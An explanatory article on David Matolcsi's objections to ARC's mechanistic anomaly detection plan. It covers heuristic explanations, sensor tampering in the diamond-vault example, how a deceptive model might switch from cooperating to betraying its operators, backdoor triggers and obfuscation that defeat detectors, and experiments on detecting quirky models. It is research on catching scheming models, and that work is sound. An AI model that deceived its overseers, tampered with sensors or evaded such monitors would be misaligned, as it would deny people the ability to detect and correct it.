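# David Matolcsi's doubts about ARC's plan for mechanistic anomaly detection

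## The method Matolcsi examined

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for ways to keep AI systems trying to do what their operators want as those systems grow more intelligent. During 2022 ARC moved almost all of its research to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). A MAD method uses a model's internal computation to flag inputs on which the model produces a familiar output for a different reason than usual. If such a method worked, people could catch an AI system doing something dangerous without knowing beforehand what form the danger would take.

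David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025. By the time he left, he had become very sceptical of the plan, and he explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sequence of three posts on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page dates them 30 April, 1 May and 2 May 2025. *Finding explanations* is about whether anyone could build the explanations of model behaviour that ARC's plan needs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* is about whether such explanations, once built, could expose abnormal behaviour. *Low Probability Estimation* covers the other use ARC had in mind for them.

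Low probability estimation (LPE) is estimating how often a model would do something too rare to appear in samples. Gabriel Wu's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) defines it as estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is a model, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a yes-or-no test on the model's output. The paper credits Matolcsi with some of the intermediate theory. In Matolcsi's example, the budget covers 10,000 runs. If the model causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 runs, the sample will probably contain none, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 will look the same as a risk of 1 in a trillion.

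ARC supported the writing of the posts and recommended them on its website to readers who want to understand the objections to its plan. By then Matolcsi worked for the European AI Office, and he stresses that the views are his own. He also admits that he never managed to present the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, who had the fullest vision of it. So when he writes that ARC has no answer to some problem, it is safest to conclude only that he heard no answer he found compelling in a year of long conversations inside ARC.

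### The diamond in the vault

ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. People would like to use the model to choose a plan that protects the diamond. If they choose a plan just because the model predicts pictures of a diamond, the plan may keep the diamond where it is, or it may involve somebody taking the diamond and doctoring the cameras. Doctoring the cameras is an example of sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good.

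The predicted pictures are the same in both cases. But a model that can predict the doctored pictures has presumably worked through the theft and the doctoring, so in some sense it has the information people want. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what its sensors or overseers would indicate. Asking the model and rewarding correct answers doesn't obviously help, because human graders can only grade answers they can check, and on those answers a model that reports "what a human would believe" gets the same grades as an honest one.

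Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to find the reason behind a model's prediction without asking the model anything. Finding the reason requires a definite notion of what a reason is.

### Explanations without proofs

ARC wants heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven arguments for why a computation behaves as it does. A mathematical proof that the model's computation must yield a certain output would also be an explanation, but ARC believes proof is too strict a standard for neural networks.

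Mathematicians already argue like this informally. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it, but most mathematicians believe it, and ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* traces the simplest argument for it to the prime number theorem and a presumption of independence. According to the theorem, a number near n has about a 1/ln n chance of being prime. If the primality of n has no bearing on that of n + 2, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². The number of pairs below N then grows roughly as N/(ln N)², which gives about 5,200 pairs below one million and increases without limit. This presumption isn't quite right, because if n is a prime above 2, n + 2 is odd and so more likely to be prime. Somebody who notices this can correct the estimate without discarding the argument, which isn't how proofs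 work. ARC would like a formal language in which a computer could write, check and correct such arguments about a neural network.

ARC means to feed its explanations into automatic procedures such as MAD and LPE, rather than have people read them. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks work internally and usually seeks an account that a person can follow. ARC doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable to humans. Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) credits ARC's main paper on the formal language for these explanations, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, with "some early inroads".

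The method would not help with a behaviour that has no explanation. ARC therefore relies on the principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why, even if a proof never came. ARC applies the same principle to neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network does, which would be an extremely unlikely coincidence if nothing in its structure explained it.

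ARC has tried to turn the principle into a statement that could be false. It considers reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is

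$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^{n}},$$

which is already below 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴ for n = 10. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking procedure V that takes a circuit together with a hint π. For every circuit with the strange property, some reasonably short hint makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no hint does. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit.) The hint plays the part of the heuristic explanation. Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that a short hint exists, and finding it could still be hopeless.

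Matolcsi calls the principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible. His most awkward case, in *Finding explanations*, is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, and ARC's researchers could not find any simple argument for it. That leaves ARC committed to the view that the conjecture is false or that a simple explanation exists and everyone has missed it. I don't think

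 that is awkward at all, a defender of the principle could reply, since a missing explanation may just be one that nobody has found yet. The trouble is that this reply is always available, which makes the informal principle very hard to refute. ARC gives that difficulty as one motive for the formal version, and says that if the conjecture turned out false it might change its research direction. Christiano has not wavered. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director, he calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and a much riskier bet that anyone can find them at an affordable cost.

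### The procedure of 2022

Christiano described the method in late 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It starts with a training set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there. The model must also predict well on this set.

The next step is to search for an explanation, π, of why the model consistently predicts pictures of a diamond. This is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to form the image, different cameras have to show consistent views of it, and the diamond has to keep its place and shape over time. Christiano wants an explanation that uses only the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the properties of the inputs. Saying that the model's makers trained it to match reality would not explain how it makes these predictions. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might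 be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and light reflects off it in the same way from one moment to the next, so the pictures agree.

The next step is to check, on a new input where the model again predicts a diamond on camera, whether π still explains the prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the frames still match, but only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made a copy. The original atoms did not stay in place, so π no longer applies. Christiano argues that π would not apply even if the replica were correct down to the last atom. The arrangement of atoms normally persists because it can withstand small disturbances, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave it looking the same. If a robber found an action that kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason throughout, Christiano thinks one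 might as well define that action as not stealing the diamond.

In Daniel Filan's interview with Mark Xu (2023), Xu illustrates ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that measures its widgets and throws out those that lie far from the average. MAD applies the same idea to the way a model reaches its output. If a model has learned to add, MAD should not flag larger numbers than the model has ever seen, provided that the model adds them with the same algorithm, but it should flag even an ordinary input that the model handles in a new way. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of the gap between f(x*) and the average of f on the training set comes from the normal reasons.

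ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three tasks: formalise what an explanation is, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation. Christiano had some intuition for why formalising and checking explanations should be possible, and expected significant progress on both within six months. He had no similar intuition for finding explanations, and called this task the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

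Christiano offered a plausibility argument there. With a formal definition and a way to verify explanations, finding them becomes a search with a clear target, which could run alongside the model's training. If an explanation never needed more parameters than the model itself, searching for it might take no more computation than searching for the model. His own counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by very simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write, but the explanation of some regularity on the grid may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. He replies that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance while the grid runs, in which case a search using a similar amount of computation should find it too. He had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample either.

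### When to raise the alarm

The explanation π will rarely consist of a single reason. A diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and one of them may be tampering. Even if the training set contains no tampering, the process that produced the set can still give it some small probability, and a thorough explanation would include it. Nobody has labelled the reasons as good or bad. Christiano's rule avoids the need for labels by considering every division of the reasons into good and bad that is compatible with a careful choice of training data.

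In the simplest version the reasons do not overlap, and they have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The user picks a number ε larger than the total share that bad reasons could have in the training set. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N).$$

For a new input, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's behavior. If any plausibly good set fails to explain the output, the method treats the input as abnormal.

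In an invented example, the diamond appears safe for one of four reasons: nobody tries to steal it (60% of cases), a thief tries and the lock holds (35%), a guard stops the thief (4%), or somebody tampers with the cameras (1%).

| Reasons left out of the set | Share still explained | Plausibly good at ε = 0.02? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
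| Guard | 0.96 | No | Yes |
| Guard and tampering | 0.95 | No | Yes, just |
| Lock | 0.65 | No | No |

At ε = 0.02, the only reason a plausibly good set can omit is tampering, so the method flags the inputs that depend on tampering and no others. At ε = 0.05, a set can also omit the guard, so the method flags a diamond that an honest guard saved, which is a false positive. At ε = 0.005, every plausibly good set must include tampering, and the heist passes as normal. Only values from 0.01 up to just below 0.04 give the right answer on all four reasons. This range exists because the rarest honest reason in this example is more common than tampering, and the method distinguishes them only by how common they are.

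For realistic explanations, Christiano replaces sets of reasons with "sub-explanations", which keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore others. He adds that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms from a sum. A search that could sort individual cases into good and bad at will would make the test useless, because it could always leave out only the case at hand while barely reducing the share explained.

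In ARC's own example of a false positive, ε is one in a billion and the diamond appears safe because of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. A new input that relies on kind number 79,927,168 then looks the same as tampering. Christiano considers such failures mild and manageable, since one can choose a smaller ε or ask the AI for plans whose reasons follow the normal distribution more closely. He worries more about good actions of a kind absent from the training set, and sketches a refinement with two sensors to handle them.

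The billion kinds may be more of a problem than he suggests. Each of them falls within the allowance of ε, so the rule as stated would flag all of these inputs, not just one in a billion. In general, the share of honest inputs it flags is the combined weight of all the honest reasons small enough to leave out, and nothing in the rule keeps that total below ε. The same problem affects Xu's more reassuring estimate for new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. He argues that if a mechanism never appeared in a million clean samples, it can hardly occur much more often than once in a million, so flagging everything unseen should produce false positives at about that rate. This is right for any single mechanism, but many rare ones can add up to a large share of all inputs.

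A smaller ε helps only if tampering is rarer than ε. Much also depends on how finely π divides the reasons. If "light reflects off a stable object" counts as one reason, it covers nearly every honest case, and those cases don't set off the alarm. If each type of object, light and camera angle counts separately, honest inputs will keep setting off the alarm because they depend on reasons that the rule can leave out. Xu hopes the right notion of mechanism will be broad, in the way that one addition algorithm covers numbers of any size. The 2022 rule takes the division as given, so any assurance that the reasons are broad enough has to come from the formal theory of explanations that ARC was still trying to develop.

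## Detecting when a deceptive model stops cooperating

ARC hoped that MAD would also catch deceptive models. A deceptive model, also called a schemer, behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. If it concludes that nobody is watching closely, it may let somebody take the diamond without tampering with the cameras. MAD would then have to detect the change in the reasons for the model's behavior in time to block the action.

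### A slow model that people can trust

People often can't agree on what should count as an anomaly, so ARC often works on a simpler problem called safe distillation, which *Research update* lists beside MAD and LPE as a possible use of heuristic explanations. In this problem, developers have a trusted model T that solves problems by reasoning in writing at great length. They train a smarter model U to solve the same problems much faster, but they fear that U is deceptive. They want a detector that takes no more compute to run than U and flags cases where U's answer differs from the one T would have given.

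*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* assumes yes-or-no answers for simplicity, so U can be trained to agree with T almost always. The detector may make occasional mistakes, as long as it rarely raises a false alarm and very probably flags a betrayal. Spot checks would not be enough, because if T reviews a random 1% of U's actions, a single catastrophic action has a 99% chance of escaping review. Training another fast network to imitate T doesn't obviously help either, because that is how the developers got U.

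This problem is easier than the vault problem because T defines what counts as an anomaly, so nobody has to decide whether a clever new defence of the diamond is normal. Detection is also possible in principle. U solves the same problems as T, so U's computation should contain most of what a detector needs to predict T's answer. A detector that used the right parts of that computation could avoid repeating T's long reasoning.

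Matolcsi objects that nobody knows how to use T to find those parts. ARC's vague plan, or at least his understanding of it, was to look for circuits in U and T that play equivalent roles. The matched circuits in U would then predict T's answer even when U's output was deceptive.

His worst case is chess. Let T be exhaustive minimax search, which considers every legal move, every reply and every reply to that, and picks the move that leaves the opponent's best play least harmful. Let U be a strong chess network. With about 35 legal moves per position, looking ahead 10 half-moves (five by each player) already gives

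$$35^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

lines of play. A computer that scored a billion lines a second would need about a month to choose one move, and a full minimax search would have to continue to the end of the game. U picks a good move without examining more than a tiny fraction of these lines. Its activations might represent something like a weak king or a trapped bishop, but minimax has no step that corresponds to a weak king. It only has the values of positions further along, and U has nowhere to store 10¹⁵ of those. The two often choose the same move because both play well. That gives a detector no evident way to see that U had found a better move and deliberately avoided it.

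Matolcsi finds realistic cases similarly hopeless, though nobody is likely to distil a real system from minimax search. U might answer in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, while T writes a long chain of thought in which each step builds on the text so far. A conclusion that T reaches after forty paragraphs may not correspond to anything identifiable in U. If both models can search the web or consult people, their agreement also depends on what is online and what people tell them. An explanation of that agreement would then have to include empirical regularities, which are patterns that the models learned from data and that nothing inside them explains further.

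Safe distillation may still be possible, since U may well contain a usable estimate of the best move even if no part of it resembles minimax. But researchers would have to find that estimate by studying U on examples of honest play, as they would without T. Matolcsi also concludes that even with a slow, reliable model, ARC would have to solve the general problem from examples. This matters beyond this one exercise because he thinks most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed a slow but reliable judge of this kind.

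### Acting for the usual reason

Without T, the detector has to compare the model's present reasons with its past ones. Matolcsi argues that for a deceptive model this comparison goes wrong however "the usual reason" is defined. If the definition is narrow, honest behaviour in an unfamiliar situation will set off the alarm. If it is broad, a betrayal may count as normal, because the model cooperated in training when that best served its long-term pursuit of power, and it turns on its operators for the same reason.

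The model may also have committed small acts of subversion in training that nobody noticed. If so, the betrayal isn't a wholly new kind of behaviour. Matolcsi suspects that no training set can be varied enough to be useful and still contain no such acts. He accepts that some definition might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed that such a definition must exist.

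Christiano had addressed deceptive models in ARC's 2022 post, with the example of a model that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but Christiano hopes that different mechanisms drive the variation in its answers. A simplified formula makes the idea easier to see. Let b(x) be the prediction that the model believes, s(x) the answer that best serves its plot, and d(x) its decision about whether to be honest, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is

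$$f(x) = d(x)\,b(x) + \bigl(1-d(x)\bigr)\,s(x).$$

If d(x) = 1 throughout training, all the variation in the model's answers comes from its beliefs, b. When d switches to 0, the answer depends on s, which explained none of the earlier variation. A detector that tracks the sources of variation could therefore flag the new answer, even though the same paperclip goal leads to both decisions.

I think this answers half of the objection, a sympathetic reader might conclude, and

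 that reader would be right. Matolcsi's broad definition explains why the model cooperates at all, whereas Christiano's method looks at what makes one answer differ from another. On that basis a betrayal need not count as business as usual just because it serves the same goal.

The narrower half of the objection still holds. Honest models can also contain decisions that came out the same way throughout training. A model that was never given a dangerous request in training may refuse one for the first time after deployment, and its refusal will depend on something that explained none of the variation during training. The detector has no evident way to distinguish this switch from the paperclip model's.

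Detection is even harder if the model commits small acts of subversion in training, because d(x) is then sometimes 0 in the training data and the explanation will include the strategic answers. Under Christiano's threshold rule, the detector can still leave these answers out of the explanation if they account for less than ε of the behaviour. If they account for more, a betrayal by the same mechanism may pass as normal. Developers can raise ε as a precaution, but this causes more false alarms.

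Christiano thinks false alarms may be tolerable here. To protect the diamond, people need to know whether an unfamiliar plan really works, but to guard against a deceptive model, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have somebody oversee them. If the flag exposes a betrayal, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. He acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, and that in others people may be unable to judge the flagged case properly.

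How useful the concession is depends on the rate of false alarms. At a million actions a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 reviews a day. A trusted model could do some of these reviews, so T is useful here even without matching circuits. Suppose T takes 1,000 times as much compute to run as U, and the detector takes the same amount as U. If the detector flags a share q of cases and T reviews them all, the average compute per case is 2 + 1,000q times that of U. This is 3 times as much if 0.1% of cases are flagged, and 52 times as much if 5% are. Matolcsi expects frequent false alarms from any method that works from examples alone, though he admits that nobody can determine the rate without an algorithm. ARC concedes in a more recent account of its research that nobody has yet turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

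### Whether mechanisms can be told apart

Christiano's answer assumes that if two mechanisms really differ, some efficient procedure can determine which one produced a given output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption on the Fermat primality test, a quick check of whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random a below n and passes n if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. For example, when a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. Every prime passes for every a, and most composite numbers fail quickly.

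Carmichael numbers are composite but pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. Such coincidences are rare. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. Somebody who studied random numbers that pass might reasonably conclude that they pass because they are prime. But no prime above 100 is divisible by 3, so if they then asked an AI for a number above 100 that passes and is divisible by 3, the smallest answer would be 561. In Christiano's analogy, primes stand for situations that look good because they are good, and Carmichael numbers stand for sensor tampering, which is rare but can be found by a search under extra constraints.

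Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which also examines square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. For 561, the test with a = 2 finds 67, whose square is 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 must be composite. Christiano therefore had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. He was still worried, because a learning process could find the Fermat test without finding a better one, as human mathematicians did for many years. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

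If no efficient procedure for recognising tampering exists, that alone would be fatal for MAD. It would also hurt other approaches, because training could not teach a model to report tampering and interpretability researchers could not find it. The example of primes and Carmichael numbers seems less threatening for deceptive models, however. A predictor that can't tell the two apart in some sense lacks the distinction. A model that betrays its operators on purpose has presumably identified the right moment to do it, so the relevant distinction exists somewhere in its computation, though people may be unable to find it.

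Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied that worry as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, and they thank Matolcsi for contributing to the early stages of the work. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker chooses another function from the class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with its trigger and has to say which, and a random guess is right half the time.

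With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of the class, written d below. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best win rate that a defender can guarantee lies between

$$1-15\,d\,\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon,$$

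or is one half where these fall lower. For d = 1,000,000, a defender can win at least 98.5% of the time if the altered function differs on one input in a billion. At one in a million, no defender can guarantee much more than a coin flip. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because a function that misbehaves so seldom has to be a strange member of its class.

The result changes when computing power is limited. A fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But if two standard kinds of cryptographic tool exist, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits. The attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that a defender who is given the whole circuit and the trigger input cannot tell that the input is the trigger.

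How far this applies to deceptive models is debatable, and Christiano and colleagues are cautious about it. Their attacker must cope with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas deceptive behaviour would arise from the model's architecture and training data without that restriction. They doubt that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction, but think it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers also have the record of training, which the defender in the paper lacks. In the construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. ARC therefore now plans to monitor training and note each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

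The same work has a more encouraging result for decision trees, which compute an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can catch the trigger by checking whether the path through the tree is unusually long. The check takes about as much computation as running the tree once, so it meets the computational limit that safe distillation sets. It also examines how the function computed its answer on this one input, which is what MAD is supposed to do. But a simple search for unusual internal activity won't always work. Thomas Read found a logic formula with a backdoor on exactly one input in which every combination of incoming values at every gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so nothing at any single gate looks rare when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible.

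### Experiments on quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on real language models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to distinguish Alice from Bob on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. An earlier version with only one name of each type was easier, probably because detectors could pick up on the name itself.

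The experimenters scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random Bob example as more anomalous than a random Alice example. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best averaged 0.852 across tasks on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Access to unlabelled test examples raised the best averages to 0.936 and 0.791. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

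| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Problems with the experimental setup explain some of the poor scores. On several tasks, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. On city populations, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice examples and never "true" in the hard ones, an extreme shift that the experimenters had not intended. The poor scores on sentiment are harder to explain this way, because Llama did learn the quirk there and the detectors still did little better than chance on average.

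Even 0.85 is far too low for a safeguard against catastrophe. If the anomaly scores of honest and dishonest cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level must flag about 80% of the honest cases to catch 99% of the dishonest ones. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests.

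The experiments don't test ARC's proposal directly. Most of the detectors measure how far a model's activations lie from their usual values, and none uses a heuristic explanation. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, describes how explanations are meant to improve on plain outlier detection, which treats every direction in activation space as equally important. ARC instead wants to find the features that cause the model to perform well and look for outliers among those. A few detectors came a little closer to this by estimating how changes to internal activations would affect the answer. They did worse overall, but sometimes scored modestly above chance where the detectors based on activations alone did not. Bob's errors also come from a faulty rule the model learned in fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well any of these detectors would do against a model that chose when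 to stop cooperating.

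## Telling sensor tampering from honest but unfamiliar actions

A detector that learns from examples will eventually encounter an honest action unlike any of them, which researchers call an out-of-distribution case. In Matolcsi's example, the training set contains no nanobots. Then a robber builds a swarm of them and grabs the diamond. The AI that protects the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The cameras correctly show the diamond in place. But both swarms rely on physics that no training example involved, so it's hard to say whether the diamond stayed "for the usual reason". Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the usual reason so that it covers this rescue and still excludes doctored cameras.

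ARC's flagging rule can't tell sensor tampering from an honest but unfamiliar action, such as defending with nanobots. Tampering may account for a tiny share of the training behaviour, and a nanobot defence accounts for none. If ε, the share of training behaviour that an explanation may leave out, is large enough to exclude tampering, it is also large enough to exclude the nanobots, so the rule flags both.

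Christiano had raised the same problem in 2022. ARC's original post on the method lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops the thief, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the training data contain no robberies, the method may flag the clever defence as readily as the tampering.

Christiano still thought the approach worth pursuing, because an AI limited to familiar mechanisms can still outdo people. Its defence can be too complicated for any human to understand and still keep the diamond on camera in the normal way. He thought extra human checks might be enough for deceptive models but not for the vault problem, where he said the method absolutely has to cope with unfamiliar situations.

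Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that a method based only on examples would sometimes raise the alarm over something like the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about how often. He feared constant false positives, for instance whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill, while they expected that only more outlandish events would set off the alarm. He isn't sure the disagreement means much without a working algorithm. In a reply under his first post, a commenter, apparently Jacob Hilton, lists false positives in MAD among the objections he finds most important. He adds that Christiano still seems to think ARC can resolve them.

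*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a more recent detector that suggests how the problem might look in practice. The detector makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the model's error changes on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the errors rise and fall together, the new input probably relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. If they don't, the detector flags it. This works very well on backdoors, and the paper offers preliminary evidence that it also picks out images from outside the training distribution. That is useful in a general anomaly detector, but a detector for the vault would have to let honest but unfamiliar actions through. The result doesn't give a false-alarm rate for such actions, because an image classifier that meets a strange image may just be guessing.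 Backdoored and out-of-distribution images do form separate clusters in the data, so the signal may contain enough information to tell them apart, although somebody would still have to decide which cluster is harmless.

### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's solution was to use more than one sensor. *Heuristic Arguments* illustrates the usual reason for this with an OpenAI experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would help, because the arm can't get in front of both. But a more capable AI could fool two cameras, so Christiano wanted to use the second sensor to locate the event that people care about.

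His sensors are a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The method traces both readings back to their nearest common cause. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a defence stops the thief, that cause is the diamond being safe. If a robber doctors the camera and puts a weight on the plate, the nearest common cause is the tampering. The nanobots would pass this test because everything strange about them happens before the diamond is safe, and the camera and plate then work as usual.

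The method searches for explanations that account for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors in training, and also for each sensor's reading on the new input, taken separately. From these, it picks the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors on the new input. If that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained, the method treats the input as suspect.

A toy version shows why this might work. Let s be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, let t be 1 if somebody tampers and 0 otherwise, and let each sensor read s + t. If s and t are independent, the agreement between the sensors in training is

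$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{camera},\text{plate}) = \operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(t).$$

Suppose the diamond is safe in 90% of training cases and someone tampers with the sensors in one case in 10,000. Then Var(s) is 0.09 and Var(t) is about 0.0001, so tampering accounts for roughly 0.1% of the agreement. If ε is 1%, an explanation can leave out Var(t) but must include Var(s).

When the new input is the nanobot rescue, an explanation must include the step from the nanobots to the diamond being safe to account for even one of the readings. Together with the Var(s) term, which the explanation has to keep, this step also explains why the readings agree, so the alarm stays silent. When a robber tampers with the sensors, an explanation can include the effects of tampering on the camera and the plate but leave out Var(t). It then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the alarm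 sounds.

The toy version needs some training cases in which the diamond goes missing, because if s never changes, Var(s) is zero. Christiano said that the real version's success also depends on details of how explanations work, and ARC mostly set it aside until those details were settled. At the time, he thought it could plausibly work for simple explanations like those in the toy version, which track variances and covariances through a computation.

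The predictor's internal structure also matters. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, point out that the intuition depends on the model first computing whether the diamond is still there and then using that result to predict every sensor. If the model handles unfamiliar cases in entirely different parts, there may be no shared step to find. A model that needed separate machinery for nanobot physics might be an example.

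Roger and colleagues tried a simple method based on this intuition. One of their datasets consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber alter a list that starts out containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the list for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond". In some programs, all three look good even though the diamond is gone. They trained a small model to predict each measurement, using all the data. They also trained it to predict whether all three would look good, but left the untrusted programs in which all three did out of the data for this task. They hoped the model would base this overall prediction on the presence of the diamond and never learn to base it on tampering.

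The resulting detector scored 0.89 at telling real diamonds from faked readings, on the same scale as the detectors for quirky models. But the overall prediction, trained alone on the same restricted data, scored 0.90. Roger and colleagues concluded that the intended mechanism probably didn't explain the good result. The method also performed poorly on their other datasets.

### Half-finished tampering

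By the time Matolcsi left ARC, its proposal for unfamiliar situations relied on what he calls the fragility of sensor tampering. He thinks Christiano's two-sensor idea was a precursor. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan to defend the diamond, the robber may get it, but both cameras will show that it's gone. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to fake both camera feeds, one may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault.

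The test needs a model that predicts what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. Let A be the full set of actions, and let c₁(S) and c₂(S) be the predicted pictures if the AI performs only the actions in S. The test flags the plan if

$$c_1(S)\neq c_2(S)\quad\text{for some } S\subseteq A.$$

This condition doesn't depend on whether the plan is familiar. Without the AI's nanobots, the robber's swarm would escape with the diamond and both cameras would show an empty vault, so the rescue would pass the test, as a locked door does.

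In each case below, a robber takes the diamond unless something stops him. The middle columns show the predicted pictures for one revealing part of each plan.

| The AI's plan | Part carried out | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Verdict on the plan | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Nothing | Empty | Empty | Honest | Yes |
| Fake both cameras | Fake camera 1 only | Diamond | Empty | Tampering | Yes |
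| Hire somebody to fake both cameras | Nothing | Empty | Empty | Honest | No |
| Guard the diamond and both cameras from a robber who fakes pictures | Guard camera 1 only | Empty | Diamond | Tampering | No |

The last plan has three parts, each of which the AI can carry out or skip, so there are eight cases. Whenever the AI guards the diamond, both cameras show a diamond, since even a faked picture matches the truth. The cameras contradict each other only when the AI guards one camera and leaves the diamond and the other camera unprotected from the robber. This happens in two of the eight cases, and one such case is enough to reject the plan.

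### How to remove part of a plan

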